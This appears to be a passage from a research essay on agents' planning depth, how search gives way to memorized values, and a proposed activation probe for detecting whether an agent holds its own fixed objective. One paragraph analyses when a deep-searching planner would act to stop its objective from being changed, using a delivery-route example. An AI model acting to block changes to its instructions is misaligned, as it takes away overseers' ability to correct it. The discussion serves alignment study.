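Suppose the robot learns the values of the corridor squares one at a time, starting at the far end.

| Corridor squares with known values | Moves it must look ahead to choose correctly |
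|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 |
| Third and fourth | 3 |
| Second to fourth | 2 |
| All four | 1 |

A robot that searches far enough goes right in every row, so its behaviour at the junction stays the same while the depth it needs falls from five to one. Similarly, people new to a town plan routes on a map, but later they remember which way to turn. As training continues, an agent's planning depth could rise while it learns to search, then fall as it memorizes the results. An agent with a depth of one could therefore be either a beginner or close to optimal.

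Leela offers a parallel. The network chooses moves and also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing those two estimates would have corrected the error without searching more than one move ahead.

No network can store exact values for every chess position, so strong agents in complicated environments will probably always need some search. The network may also compute its value estimates by looking ahead internally, so an agent that seems to look one step ahead may be searching further. Even so, planning depth may not rise steadily as an agent approaches the best possible behaviour.

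### Unbounded search and the choice of objective

An agent with unlimited planning depth would consider every possible plan, predict their consequences as well as its information allowed, and choose the plan with the highest expected value. This choice would be optimal for whatever objective the agent had, but the objective is still an input, as it was for the delivery robot that pursued whatever goal it was given.

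Deep search and a fixed utility function don't require each other. A route planner with unlimited search could find a delivery company's fastest routes on Monday and its cheapest on Tuesday, with no fixed trade-off between time and fuel. An agent with a fixed utility function can pursue an aim decades away by looking one step ahead, if it knows the exact long-term value of each state it could reach next.

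Deep search makes it easier for a planner to find ways to stop anyone from changing its objective, but the planner has a reason to use them only if its objective extends past the time of the change and its search includes actions that affect its own instructions. If Monday's instruction were to minimize delivery times for the whole year, the planner could foresee that Tuesday's instruction would slow the deliveries down, and its best plan might include preventing that instruction. If the objective covers only Monday's deliveries, searching further gives the planner no reason to interfere on Tuesday.

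### A probe for shared values

Whether an agent's objective is fixed depends on how it values outcomes, so a more useful probe would test for the same representation of value in unrelated tasks. Suppose an agent has to weigh speed against safety when moving a database and when scheduling a clinic's appointments. A researcher could train a probe on the database task to predict how strongly the agent favours the safer option, then apply it to the clinic task without retraining. If the probe worked there, the researcher could steer the agent's activations along the probe's direction in both tasks and check whether its choices shifted toward safety by similar amounts.

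The test should also vary the instructions. If the representation changed whenever the user asked for speed, the agent might have a general way of storing whatever priority it is given. If part of the representation stayed the same under opposite instructions and still affected choices the instructions left open, that would be evidence that the agent had its own objective. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show whether this part was growing.

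The probe could easily pick up something simpler, such as words about danger, so the researcher would need examples in which the safer option sounded risky. The probe might also find nothing. Hanna and Ameisen found that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and rhymes, and models may store values piecemeal too. If steering along the database direction had no effect in the clinic, the agent might still make the same trade-off in both settings through separate mechanisms, and the researcher could see this consistency only in the agent's choices.
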